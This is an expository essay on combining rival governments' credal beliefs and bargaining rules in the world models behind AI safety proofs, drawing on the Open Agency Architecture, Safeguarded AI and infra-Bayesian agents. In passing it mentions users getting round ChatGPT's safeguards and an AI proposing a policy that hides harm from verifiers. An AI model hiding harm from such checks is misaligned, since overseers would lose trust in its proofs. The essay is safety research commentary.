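# Merging Rival Parties' Beliefs in AI World Models through Credal Sets and Bargaining

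## Safety proofs, world models and beliefs held as sets of probabilities

A safety proof for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a mathematical argument that the system will keep the probability of a specified harm below a specified limit. The proof requires a formal description of the world in which the system will act and a formal definition of harm, neither of which can be derived from mathematics. A regulator dealing with a single company can specify both. Rival governments that want to run a powerful system jointly may agree on neither, and a proof based on one government's assumptions gives the others little reason to sign an agreement.

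Some proposals, chiefly the Open Agency Architecture and its successor, the British research programme Safeguarded AI, would let each government state its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, and would then use a bargaining rule to choose the AI system's behaviour. Whether this could produce a proof that every signatory has reason to accept depends on what a safety proof establishes and on what it means to hold a belief as a set of probability distributions.

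### The three parts of a safety proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find faults in an AI system, but passing tests does not show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users still got round its safeguards within a day of its release. For high-stakes systems, they want a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

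The world model describes how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. Without one, engineers can prove only facts about the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a dam controller never opens a gate by more than two metres. Whether anybody drowns downstream also depends on rainfall, rivers and people, so a proof about drowning needs a model of those. The safety specification is a formal description of what must not happen, usually with an upper limit on its probability. The verifier is a program that shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

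A policy π maps everything the AI system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next (the set may contain only one). A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permissible range. For example, if ψ(π, m) is the highest probability of serious harm that m allows under π, the permissible range might be anything up to 1.5%.

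Rival governments don't need to trust the person or AI system that finds the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) relies on proof certificates, which are files that accompany an answer and let a very simple program check it. A powerful, opaque AI system can search for the proof, and each government can run its own checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues estimate at a few hundred lines of human-written code. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which governments could ratify in large part because each could verify what the others were doing.

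However, the checker confirms only that if the world behaves as m describes, policy π keeps the probability of harm, as ψ defines it, within the limit. A government that rejects m can accept the proof and still learn nothing about the risk it thinks it faces. The same is true of a government that accepts m but would have written a different specification.

Even mild doubt about the model weakens the guarantee a safety proof can give. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in the real world. If ε is one in a thousand and n is fifteen, that lower bound is about 98.5%. Doubt about the model then uses up a risk allowance of 1.5%, even if the AI system does nothing risky within the model. A second government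 that puts ε at one in ten thousand gets a bound of about 99.85% from the same proof.

Governments rarely dispute physics, but building the model from it would not remove their disagreements. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss models that engineers derive from physical law, but they concede that physics alone will not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells. They expect models of economies and human behaviour to be weaker still, and these are the subjects on which rival governments are most likely to differ. To people who doubt that an adequate world model is possible, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. That seems right, and it helps a government identify the exact assumption it rejects, but it does not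 resolve the disagreement. Dalrymple also wants teams of humans to audit the models, which are to serve as the "root of trust" for certification, so in a treaty it will matter whose teams do the auditing.

### Credal sets

Suppose two governments, A and B, may deploy a joint AI system if the probability of serious harm is at most 1.5%. Each has a set of probability distributions it considers credible, not a single estimate. A's distributions put the probability of harm between 0.5% and 1.9%, and B's put it between 0.1% and 0.8%. If each had to name one number, A would say 1.7% and B would say 0.3%.

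The reason to keep the ranges is the distinction between *risk* and *Knightian uncertainty*. A roulette wheel involves risk, because the odds are known even though the outcome is not. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921, is uncertainty to which no single probability can be attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r, so no single distribution yields both preferences.

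A set of distributions can account for these choices. Suppose red has probability 1/3 in every member of the set, while blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case takes red over blue, because 1/3 is more than 0, and then takes "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", because 2/3 is more than 1/3. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them. That suspicion may be quite reasonable between rival governments.

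The technical name for such a set is a *credal set*, and theorists usually take it to be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. One can picture a committee in which each member holds one complete and definite opinion. For a credal set C and an event H, such as serious harm, the lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any member gives:

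L(H) = min { p(H) : p in C }

U(H) = max { p(H) : p in C }

For A, L(H) is 0.5% and U(H) is 1.9%. Since U(H) = 1 − L(not H), A's lower probability that no serious harm occurs is 98.1%. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) points out that with one distribution, low confidence in an event forces high confidence in its opposite, whereas a person with little information may have low confidence in both. A set of distributions can represent that person's beliefs.

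The same idea extends from events to payoffs. If f(ω) is the payoff when the world turns out to be ω, then its expected value under p is Eₚ(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), and the lower expectation is the smallest such value:

L(f) = min { Eₚ(f) : p in C }

Suppose the joint system earns A 100 million if nothing goes seriously wrong and costs A 4,000 million if something does. If the probability of harm is h, A's expected payoff in millions is 100 − 4,100h. A's best distribution, with h at 0.5%, gives 79.5 million, and its worst, with h at 1.9%, gives 22.1 million, which is A's lower expectation. Lower probability is the special case of lower expectation in which f pays 1 if H happens and 0 otherwise.

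Convexity requires A to count every mixture of its experts' views as credible, but this doesn't affect whether a limit on the probability of harm is met. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that when a set consists of a finite list of distributions and their mixtures, the lower and upper probabilities always occur at members of the list. If A built its set from the models of five institutes, it would need to check only those five.

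The interval from L to U only summarises the belief, however, which is the whole set of distributions. It leaves out how the probabilities of different events limit each other. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, and these add up to 4/3, which is more than any probability can be. The upper probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, because a distribution that gives more probability to blue gives less to yellow. Similarly, a government that bounds each hazard separately and adds up the worst cases gets a figure that is safe but possibly far too high.

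The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea back to John Maynard Keynes, who held in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed credal sets from the 1970s on, most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). For Levi, a range can be a considered judgement that any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence, rather than a sign that someone has not examined their own beliefs closely enough. He also insisted that the sets be convex, because he saw mixtures of opinions as possible ways to resolve conflicts between them, though the encyclopedia finds his case for averaging thinly argued. The statistician Peter Walley gathered the mathematics into a general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the book largely responsible for the field's name.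 Economists began using sets of distributions for a different reason, to explain choices like those in Ellsberg's urn.

### Deciding with a set

A government with a single probability distribution can rank every option by expected value. If it has a set of distributions, they may produce different rankings, and it needs a rule for deciding what to do when that happens.

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if applying the worst-case rule, also known as maxmin, to some closed, convex set of distributions. The rule is to prefer option f to option g when L(f) is at least L(g). The most distinctive axiom, which captures a liking for hedges, is that someone who finds two uncertain options equally good never thinks a mixture of them worse. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a unanimity rule, under which f is better than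 g only if Eₚ(f) is at least Eₚ(g) for every p in the set. If f has the higher expected value under some distributions and g under others, the rule gives no ranking.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, fitted both rules to the same set of probabilities. They use the unanimity rule for choices that a person can convince others are right, and they liken this ability to having a proof. The worst-case rule covers choices that others cannot convince the person are wrong. Two assumptions connect the rules. The first is that the worst-case rule must endorse every choice the unanimity rule endorses. The second is that the person picks an option whose value does not depend on the unknown facts over an uncertain one, unless the unanimity rule endorses the uncertain one. They call this second assumption *Caution* and admit that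 it is demanding.

For a fixed limit, the two rules give the same result, because the largest p(H) in a set is at most 1.5% exactly when every p(H) in it is. We can therefore define a test without choosing between them. A system is *acceptable by a party's own beliefs* when the specification's limit holds under every distribution in that party's credal set. B accepts the system because its upper probability is 0.8%, while A does not because its upper probability is 1.9%. A's beliefs do not establish that the system is unsafe either, since some of its distributions put the risk at a third of the limit, but the burden of proof is on those who want to deploy the system.

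The rules give different results once governments compare options. Suppose the arrangement the AI system would replace carries a well-measured 1.6% probability of the same harm. Some of A's distributions favour the AI system and others favour the old arrangement, so the unanimity rule gives no answer. The worst-case rule keeps the old arrangement because 1.6% is lower than the AI system's worst case of 1.9%, even though 1.6% also exceeds the 1.5% limit.

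Critics of the worst-case rule object that it hands the decision to the gloomiest distribution in the set, however little there is to be said for it. Gilboa and colleagues take the point seriously and mention versions in which people act on a smaller set than the one that represents the hard evidence. That helps, but somebody has to choose which distributions to drop, and in a negotiation A will not want B to do it. The objection also bites less here than it might, since A's single best number, 1.7%, is over the limit too. (The midpoint of A's range, 1.2%, is under it. Nothing obliges a government to regard the middle of its range as its best guess.)

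The usual objection to unanimity is that it can prevent a decision. For example, a person who uses the rule cannot rank a bet on heads against a bet on tails when the coin's bias is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this result on the grounds that sets of probabilities exist partly to represent options that a person has no grounds to compare. But a treaty body must still act when a decision is due, and in practice it falls back on the default option.

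Taking decisions one at a time has a less obvious problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made prominent. One bet on that coin loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and another does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, even though together they pay 5 whichever way the coin lands. Governments that license AI systems one at a time could make the same mistake with two systems whose dangers offset each other.

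### Facts, values and tolerance for risk

A and B disagree about facts. They consider the same event and use the same limit, and differ only over how probable the event is. The natural remedy is more evidence. Each government conditions every distribution in its set on the test results, and the ranges should narrow and move closer together.

Evidence does not always narrow a range of probabilities. Take a government that professes complete ignorance, with a range for some hypothesis from 0 to 100%. Each probability h in that range becomes ha / (ha + (1 − h)b) after the evidence, where a and b are the probabilities of that evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If neither a nor b is zero, 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values between them still fill the whole range. Such a government can never accept anything, whatever such tests show. This did not trouble Walley, who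 thought total ignorance a trivial state of mind and noted that someone who starts with an only slightly narrower set can learn. Evidence can even widen a range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose someone writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, and then tosses it. A person who knows nothing about X sees only that "X" landed face up. The coin shows heads exactly if X is true, so the person's probability of heads, which was one half, now ranges from 0 to 1.

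What counts as "serious harm" depends on the parties' values. If A counts a week-long blackout and B counts only deaths, then 1.9% and 0.8% are probabilities of different events, and comparing them doesn't show who has the better model. In the definition Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, an event causes harm when it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of well-being and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Someone has to choose both the scale of well-being and the default. Dalrymple's sample specification counts people whom the AI system injures and who would not have been injured had it done nothing, which excludes anyone it fails to rescue. A government with poor hospitals might well object to that exclusion. In the sketched definition, the default level is also part of the causal model, so a dispute about values can arise inside the world model, which negotiators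 might expect to be purely scientific.

The limit expresses tolerance for risk. With their present beliefs, both governments accept the system at any limit of 1.9% or more, both reject it below 0.8%, and only B accepts it in between. Raising the limit to 2% would therefore lead A to accept the system without any change in its beliefs about it. Tolerance is also separate from expected gain. On the payoffs above, A expects to gain at least 22.1 million under every distribution it considers credible, so even the unanimity rule ranks deployment above doing nothing, but the system still fails A's test.

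## What the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI propose

Governments A and B need a procedure for getting from their separate beliefs to a single policy. David "davidad" Dalrymple sketched one in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He called it an early draft, and in 2024 he added a note that his thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme had largely overtaken it. This section still goes through the draft in order, because it says more than the thesis about what happens when the parties disagree.

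Dalrymple wanted an AI system powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI for a limited period, while researchers worked out how to build systems that people could trust indefinitely. His architecture uses separate components to learn how the world works and what people want, to plan, and to act in real time. In their explanation of the plan, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare the result to an international organisation rather than a single agent.

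### From the world model to the vote

An agenda-setting system would help the parties' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers would write a formal world model from scientific data, and people would review it much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers would look for events that the model allows but experts would find very surprising, since the model is likely to be wrong there.

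Just as version control records who changed each line of a program and who approved the change, Dalrymple's system would record which parties have reviewed each piece of the world model, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. For instance, A might accept the work of B's hydrologists on how a river responds to a dam, while each government keeps its own estimate of how often grid operators ignore a warning.

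Other AI services, the elicitors, would help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. They would also look for outcomes that meet every stated requirement but that people would still hate. A second version-control system would store these preferences, because a change to the world model can change what a preference means. For example, if the modellers split "blackout" into local and national outages, A has to say which it had in mind.

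The search for a policy uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, inside the world model. The learner would try many weightings of the parties' preferences, and a verified simulator would generate ways the learner's current policy could go wrong. The aim is to find a range of policies on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off.

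A bargaining solver would calculate each policy's utility to each party and select a Pareto-optimal solution, which may be a lottery. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, another is worth the reverse, and the only compromise is worth 3 to each. A fair coin toss between the first two is worth 5 to each on average, so both prefer it to the compromise. Neither government would let the other toss the coin, so Dalrymple suggests a public source of randomness such as drand, a service in which several independent organisations jointly generate random numbers that anyone can check.

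The parties would then receive reports on the chosen policy and on what is expected to happen without it. They would decide by weighted majority vote whether to deploy the system, or use another rule that a weighted majority prefers. This is a weaker condition than acceptance by every signatory. If B has more weight than A, B is a majority by itself and can deploy the system over A's objection, unless B has agreed beforehand to require unanimity.

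Dalrymple acknowledges that all this depends on several hypotheses. People must be able to build a good enough world model and understand it. They must also find a list of requirements that rules out catastrophe without having to capture everything people value. Kolly and Segerie give his analogy that keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you know nothing about music. Checking a policy against the model must be computationally feasible, and engineers must be able to train AI systems that stop at a set time. Dalrymple expects that if any hypothesis is false, this will become clear before deployment, and the project will flop rather than cause a catastrophe. That is plausible if nobody can find a proof, but less so if every party has left the same danger out of the model, because the proof then succeeds without accounting for that danger.

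### The missing rules

The 2022 draft has one world model with the parties' disagreements marked on it. Dalrymple went further in an answer that Kolly and Segerie print in their annex, writing that the architecture would elicit "independent goal specifications and even differing world-models" from the stakeholders and then apply a bargaining solution to the Pareto frontier of policies.

He does not specify which bargaining solution to use. Pareto optimality alone excludes very little. For example, a policy that gives B everything and A nothing is Pareto optimal if every change that helps A hurts B. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is one of several rules that would narrow the choice. The annex's roadmap comes closest to a decision, describing the mechanism as "a bit like the S-process", a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to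 divide grant money.

He also doesn't say whether or how to combine differing world models. This matters because the solver needs a figure for each party's utility, which depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. With the payoffs used earlier, deployment is worth at least 22.1 million to A according to A's beliefs, but at least 67.2 million according to B's. A solver that used B's beliefs would credit A with about three times the gain A thinks it can count on, and might favor B in the deal to compensate.

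Whether the system meets the 1.5% safety limit depends just as much on how the two governments' distributions are merged. Averaging them with equal weights gives an upper probability of harm of 1.35%, so the system passes. Keeping every distribution that either government finds credible gives 1.9%, so it fails. Dalrymple does not endorse either method.

When a reader objected that the plan was far too ambitious, Dalrymple agreed that work should start with much simpler worlds. Forecasters would write a model that links actions to outcomes, and a broader group of stakeholders would say how much they value each outcome. This would be a sensible first experiment, but it avoids the problem of differing models by leaving the factual model to the forecasters instead of the parties.

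He addresses who counts as a stakeholder in the annex, where he says the approach also needs a substantive answer about who gets the most bargaining power. He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities. In a treaty, the signatories are known but their bargaining weights are not.

### A political bargain in place of outer alignment

Kolly and Segerie make this one of their main criticisms. *Outer alignment* means giving an AI system an objective that matches what people really want, and they object that the architecture replaces it with whatever the stakeholders negotiate. They ask who the stakeholders would be (their examples include countries, religions, companies and future generations), how to represent and weight them, and how to measure what each gains or loses. They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first, but are unsure how robust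 the approach is.

Dalrymple responds mostly by limiting what the bargain has to settle. Most of the requirements would be prohibitions, so the parties would need to agree on some definite harms and a minimum of good outcomes, not on a full account of human values. In the comments on his post, he compares this to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around what definitely counts as bad. He also accepts that the plan is a compromise and justifies it by short timelines and the lack of theoretical progress on anything better.

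He argues that governments will be more willing to join a coalition if they can see in advance how it will govern the resulting AI system. He adds that this works only if they believe even the winner of an AI race would face a real chance of catastrophe.

The criticism seems weaker for a treaty than for a company that claims to build AI on everyone's behalf, because rival governments have no agreed objective that a negotiated one could fall short of. But prohibitions don't remove the dispute over values, since A and B may still define serious harm differently. Dalrymple's condition for joining is a belief about probabilities, and rivals may differ on that too.

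The Gaia Network, a variant proposed in 2023, would postpone the need for a shared model. It would be a web of many models, each tied to a particular real system, such as one farm, and constantly checked against data from that system. Several models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicts best. The network doesn't require formal proofs. Its designers have run a pilot that helped farmers and conservation projects measure their environmental impact.

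A record of predictions can settle an argument about crop yields within a few seasons, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because A's and B's models may have equally good records. Without a proof, a government also has no certificate to check.

### Why convex sets of distributions

The 2022 draft calls the world model "infra-Bayesian", but Dalrymple explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets. Engineers can chain credal sets together, which is one reason to use them in a model with thousands of parts. Suppose a fault puts a power grid into state 1 or state 2 with equal, known probability. The probability of serious harm is between 0.2% and 1% in state 1, and between 0.6% and 3% in state 2. The overall probability is then between 0.4% and 2%, the averages of the lower and upper figures. If nobody knows the odds of the two states, these averages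 can't be calculated, and the range widens to between 0.2% and 3%.

Either way, the result is another convex set of distributions, which the next part of the model can use as input. Mathematicians call a structure with a suitable chaining rule a *monad*, and Dalrymple regards convex sets of distributions as the standard monad for combining risk with Knightian uncertainty.

The sets are also meant to catch an AI system that proposes a harmful policy. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Dalrymple's post, people build a world model and interpret it conservatively, as a convex set that they hope contains something close to reality. A policy must meet the specification under every model in the set. If a policy hides some harm, the hope is that at least one model predicts that harm, so the proof that the policy meets the specification fails. The set therefore has to be wide enough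 to expose such policies but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass.

The reader pointed out that much of the plan depends on this assumption, and that if it is right, somebody should be able to build a small example. The reader says Dalrymple agreed.

### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, extends credal sets so that an agent can learn from evidence without abandoning its earlier plans. In Ellsberg's urn, an example of why this is difficult, someone who judges bets by their worst case prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow".

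Somebody then draws a marble, announces that it isn't yellow, and offers the person a chance to switch bets. If the person conditions every distribution on this, the probability of blue could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. The worst-case rule now favours red, so the person switches. But both bets win if the marble is yellow, so the person knew from the start that the choice mattered only if the marble wasn't yellow.

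Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe how the theory avoids such reversals. It replaces each probability distribution μ with an *affine measure*, which also has a scale λ and an offset b. If E(f) is the expected value of a payoff f under μ, the affine measure gives f the value

a(f) = λE(f) + b

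and the agent judges f by the smallest such value in its set. When evidence rules something out, the agent does not just delete it. It adds the payoff it would have expected from the excluded possibilities to the offset.

Let β, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, be the probability of drawing blue from the urn. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − β. Both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the offset after the news is also 2/3 − β. The bet that includes red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which may be as low as 1/3. The bet that includes blue is worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever β is, so the person keeps the original bet. Governments that review a joint AI system every year would want the same consistency. Without it, a government could sign in good faith and then want to withdraw after receiving evidence it had already planned for.

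The theory also covers environments that respond to an agent's policy, not just its actions, as when a rival government predicts how an AI system would react to an attack. Aryal and colleagues tested this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a reward of 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1. Leaving the second box is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and their agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold.

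Dalrymple deliberately leaves out a further development, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an AI system reasons about itself as part of the physical world. He expects policies built on it to fail conservative safety requirements because they would be aware of their own situation and pursue their goals without clear limits.

The mathematics is a practical obstacle to an international project. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the theory, and a government can hardly audit a model that its own scientists don't understand. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. One of them later reviewed the plan's progress and said he did not recommend such approaches to policymakers, mainly because there were no prototypes.

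### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept agent that uses infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It stores only the corner points of its set of affine measures, which are enough to calculate each policy's worst case, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. When the set contains a single measure, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

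Their most informative experiment has two levers, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which lever is which, or whether its world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying lever sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and judges each lever by the worse of the two cases.

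When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that correctly put the probability of a risky world at 99% did equally well, but one that put it at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The overconfident agent's median regret (the reward it lost compared with the best policy for its world) was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct estimate had a median regret of 0.4 and a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

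So if A and B cannot agree on how likely the dangerous world is, choosing by the worst case protects them from the more optimistic government's mistakes, but gives up a lot if that government is right. The comparison slightly favors the infra-Bayesian agent, though, because Aryal and colleagues report no Bayesian agent with an intermediate estimate, such as 50%. With losses of 1,000 at stake, such an agent might well have avoided the trap too.

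The agent was also safe only because its credal set included the risky world. It considers a few hypotheses and repeatedly faces the same decision in unchanging circumstances, a much simpler problem than modeling a power grid. It has only one credal set, so the experiments do not address how to combine two parties' sets.

### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple took his plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, where Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with £59 million. In his thesis for the programme, Dalrymple again wanted one mathematical framework for risk and Knightian uncertainty. One open question he listed was whether the sets could include distributions whose probabilities sum to less than one, which would allow for processes that never finish. ARIA also funded Kosoy's work on the theory behind infra-Bayesianism.

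The bargaining became part of a work area called TA1.4, Sociotechnical Integration. Its researchers were to help diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, suggest quantitative bargaining solutions, and design ways to finally decide whether to deploy a system. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4 million for this work over up to 18 months. It asked for ways to establish how often a society will accept accidents of each size, as regulators do for nuclear power and aviation. Each party's tolerance for risk would then be a curve, rather than a single point like the 1.5% limit.

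The call presented it as an open question which bargaining mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". That list omits differences in beliefs about how the world works. One suggestion was to combine several parties' lists of states to reach or avoid into a single score for a whole course of events. Another was to search the Pareto frontier efficiently for the policy that a given bargaining solution selects. Neither suggestion addresses parties who predict different consequences from the same policy.

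ARIA chose six teams:

| Leaders | Institution | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | Law-following AI |
| Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute | Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society |
| Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations | AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations |
| Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe, Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification |
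| Markus Brill | University of Warwick | Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach |
| Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure |

Brill's and Ovadya's projects are the most relevant to how several parties could decide on a specification. The work by Berrang, Giacobbe and Zhang matters for rivals, who may want to prove that a system is safe without revealing how it works. None of the six titles mentions combining conflicting world models.

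Dalrymple also wanted the programme's modelling languages and proof checkers to be open source, because they might become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that lets several actors verify certificates that each other's AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. The actors would still have to agree on the norms and on the world model behind the certificates. ARIA's first offers of collaboration went mainly to countries whose citizens Britain exempts from security vetting for sensitive research, a group that includes the United States and Japan but not China or Russia.

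Dalrymple modelled a two-player game to show that rivals might cooperate. Each player either commits to using advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees or races ahead with mainstream methods. If the players think the safe route needs 30 years of research and yields 3% of unrestrained AI's economic value in the meantime, neither wants to cooperate. If they think it needs 13 years and yields 6%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does too.

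The model assumes that a player who loses the race to a safe design still gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, on the grounds that a safe design would be multilateral. This takes for granted the fair division the bargaining is supposed to produce. The model also gives both players the same probability that mainstream AI ends in an accident. Dalrymple's calculations show that if this probability is low, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does. If A and B disagree about the probability, A may see a stag hunt where B sees a prisoner's dilemma.

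### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Until the programme changed direction in November 2025, ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning, including AI systems trained to be easy to verify. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had expected to select no team. Frontier models had improved faster than he had predicted, and he thought many of the relevant abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

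In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

In version 2.0 of the thesis (2026), Ammann adds a reason that matters more for rival governments. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools. The applications start with cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. The programme ends in 2027. In the 2023 annex,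 Dalrymple had hoped an international consortium would build the Open Agency Architecture by 2029.

Much of the technical plan remains. Ammann still wants a single framework for risk and Knightian uncertainty, version control for models, and tools that help several parties state their goals and assumptions. TA1.4 also continues, with interest in bargaining solutions now extending to cases where information about the parties' preferences is incomplete. She stresses that a proof's value depends on who is prepared to act on it. However, her examples are a regulator that accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component, and the thesis no longer mentions a platform for checking compliance with international norms.

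The new version control would merge changes to a world model automatically and, when two changes conflict, identify the constraint they violate. That would catch contradictions, but A's upper probability of 1.9% and B's of 0.8% need not violate any constraint, since each can belong to a consistent set of beliefs. For subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence is mixed, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. Governments are especially likely to disagree about such subjects, and A is not much reassured to learn that a model it rejects is consistent.

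## Averaging the parties' beliefs into one probability

The simplest way to give governments A and B a common world model is to average their beliefs. Statisticians and philosophers use the term *opinion pooling* for any rule that combines several people's probabilities into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the best-known rule to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the field mainly with experts in mind. Experts on a panel usually want to reach a common view, but rival governments may not.

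Most pooling rules take one distribution from each person, so A and B must each give a single probability of serious harm. (Other rules pool whole sets of distributions.) As before, A gives 1.7% and B gives 0.3%.

### Linear and geometric pools

Let a(H) and b(H) be the probabilities that A and B give to an event H, and let w be A's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average:

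w × a(H) + (1 − w) × b(H)

With equal weights, it puts serious harm at 1.0%.

The geometric pool multiplies instead of adding. It works on possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how things might turn out, and gives each world ω the probability

c × a(ω)ʷ × b(ω)¹⁻ʷ

where c is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. If the only worlds are "harm" and "no harm" and the weights are equal, the products before rescaling are √(0.017 × 0.003), or about 0.0071, and √(0.983 × 0.997), or about 0.9900. Rescaling them gives harm a probability of about 0.72%.

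Both pools fall below the 1.5% limit, although A's own estimate exceeds it. A would need more than about 86% of the weight in the linear pool, or 93% in the geometric one, to push the result over the limit. The geometric pool is also more sensitive to very small numbers, so for rare disasters it favours the more optimistic party. If B had said 0.01% instead of 0.3%, the linear pool would have fallen only to 0.855%, but the geometric pool would have fallen to 0.13%.

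### Requirements that conflict

Theorists usually choose a pooling rule by listing the properties it should have and checking which rules have them. *Eventwise independence* means that the collective probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the parties give to that event. *Unanimity preservation* means that if all the parties hold the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. A rule is *externally Bayesian* if updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward. *Independence preservation* means that if every party treats two events as independent, the pool does too.

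| Requirement | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes |
| Externally Bayesian | No | Yes |
| Independence preservation | No | No |

The table leaves out the trivial case in which one party has all the weight, which meets every requirement.

Without eventwise independence, the way negotiators divide up the possibilities can change the result. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example in which two people agree that the probability of no rain is 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If they pool geometrically over all three outcomes, the pooled probability of no rain is 52%.

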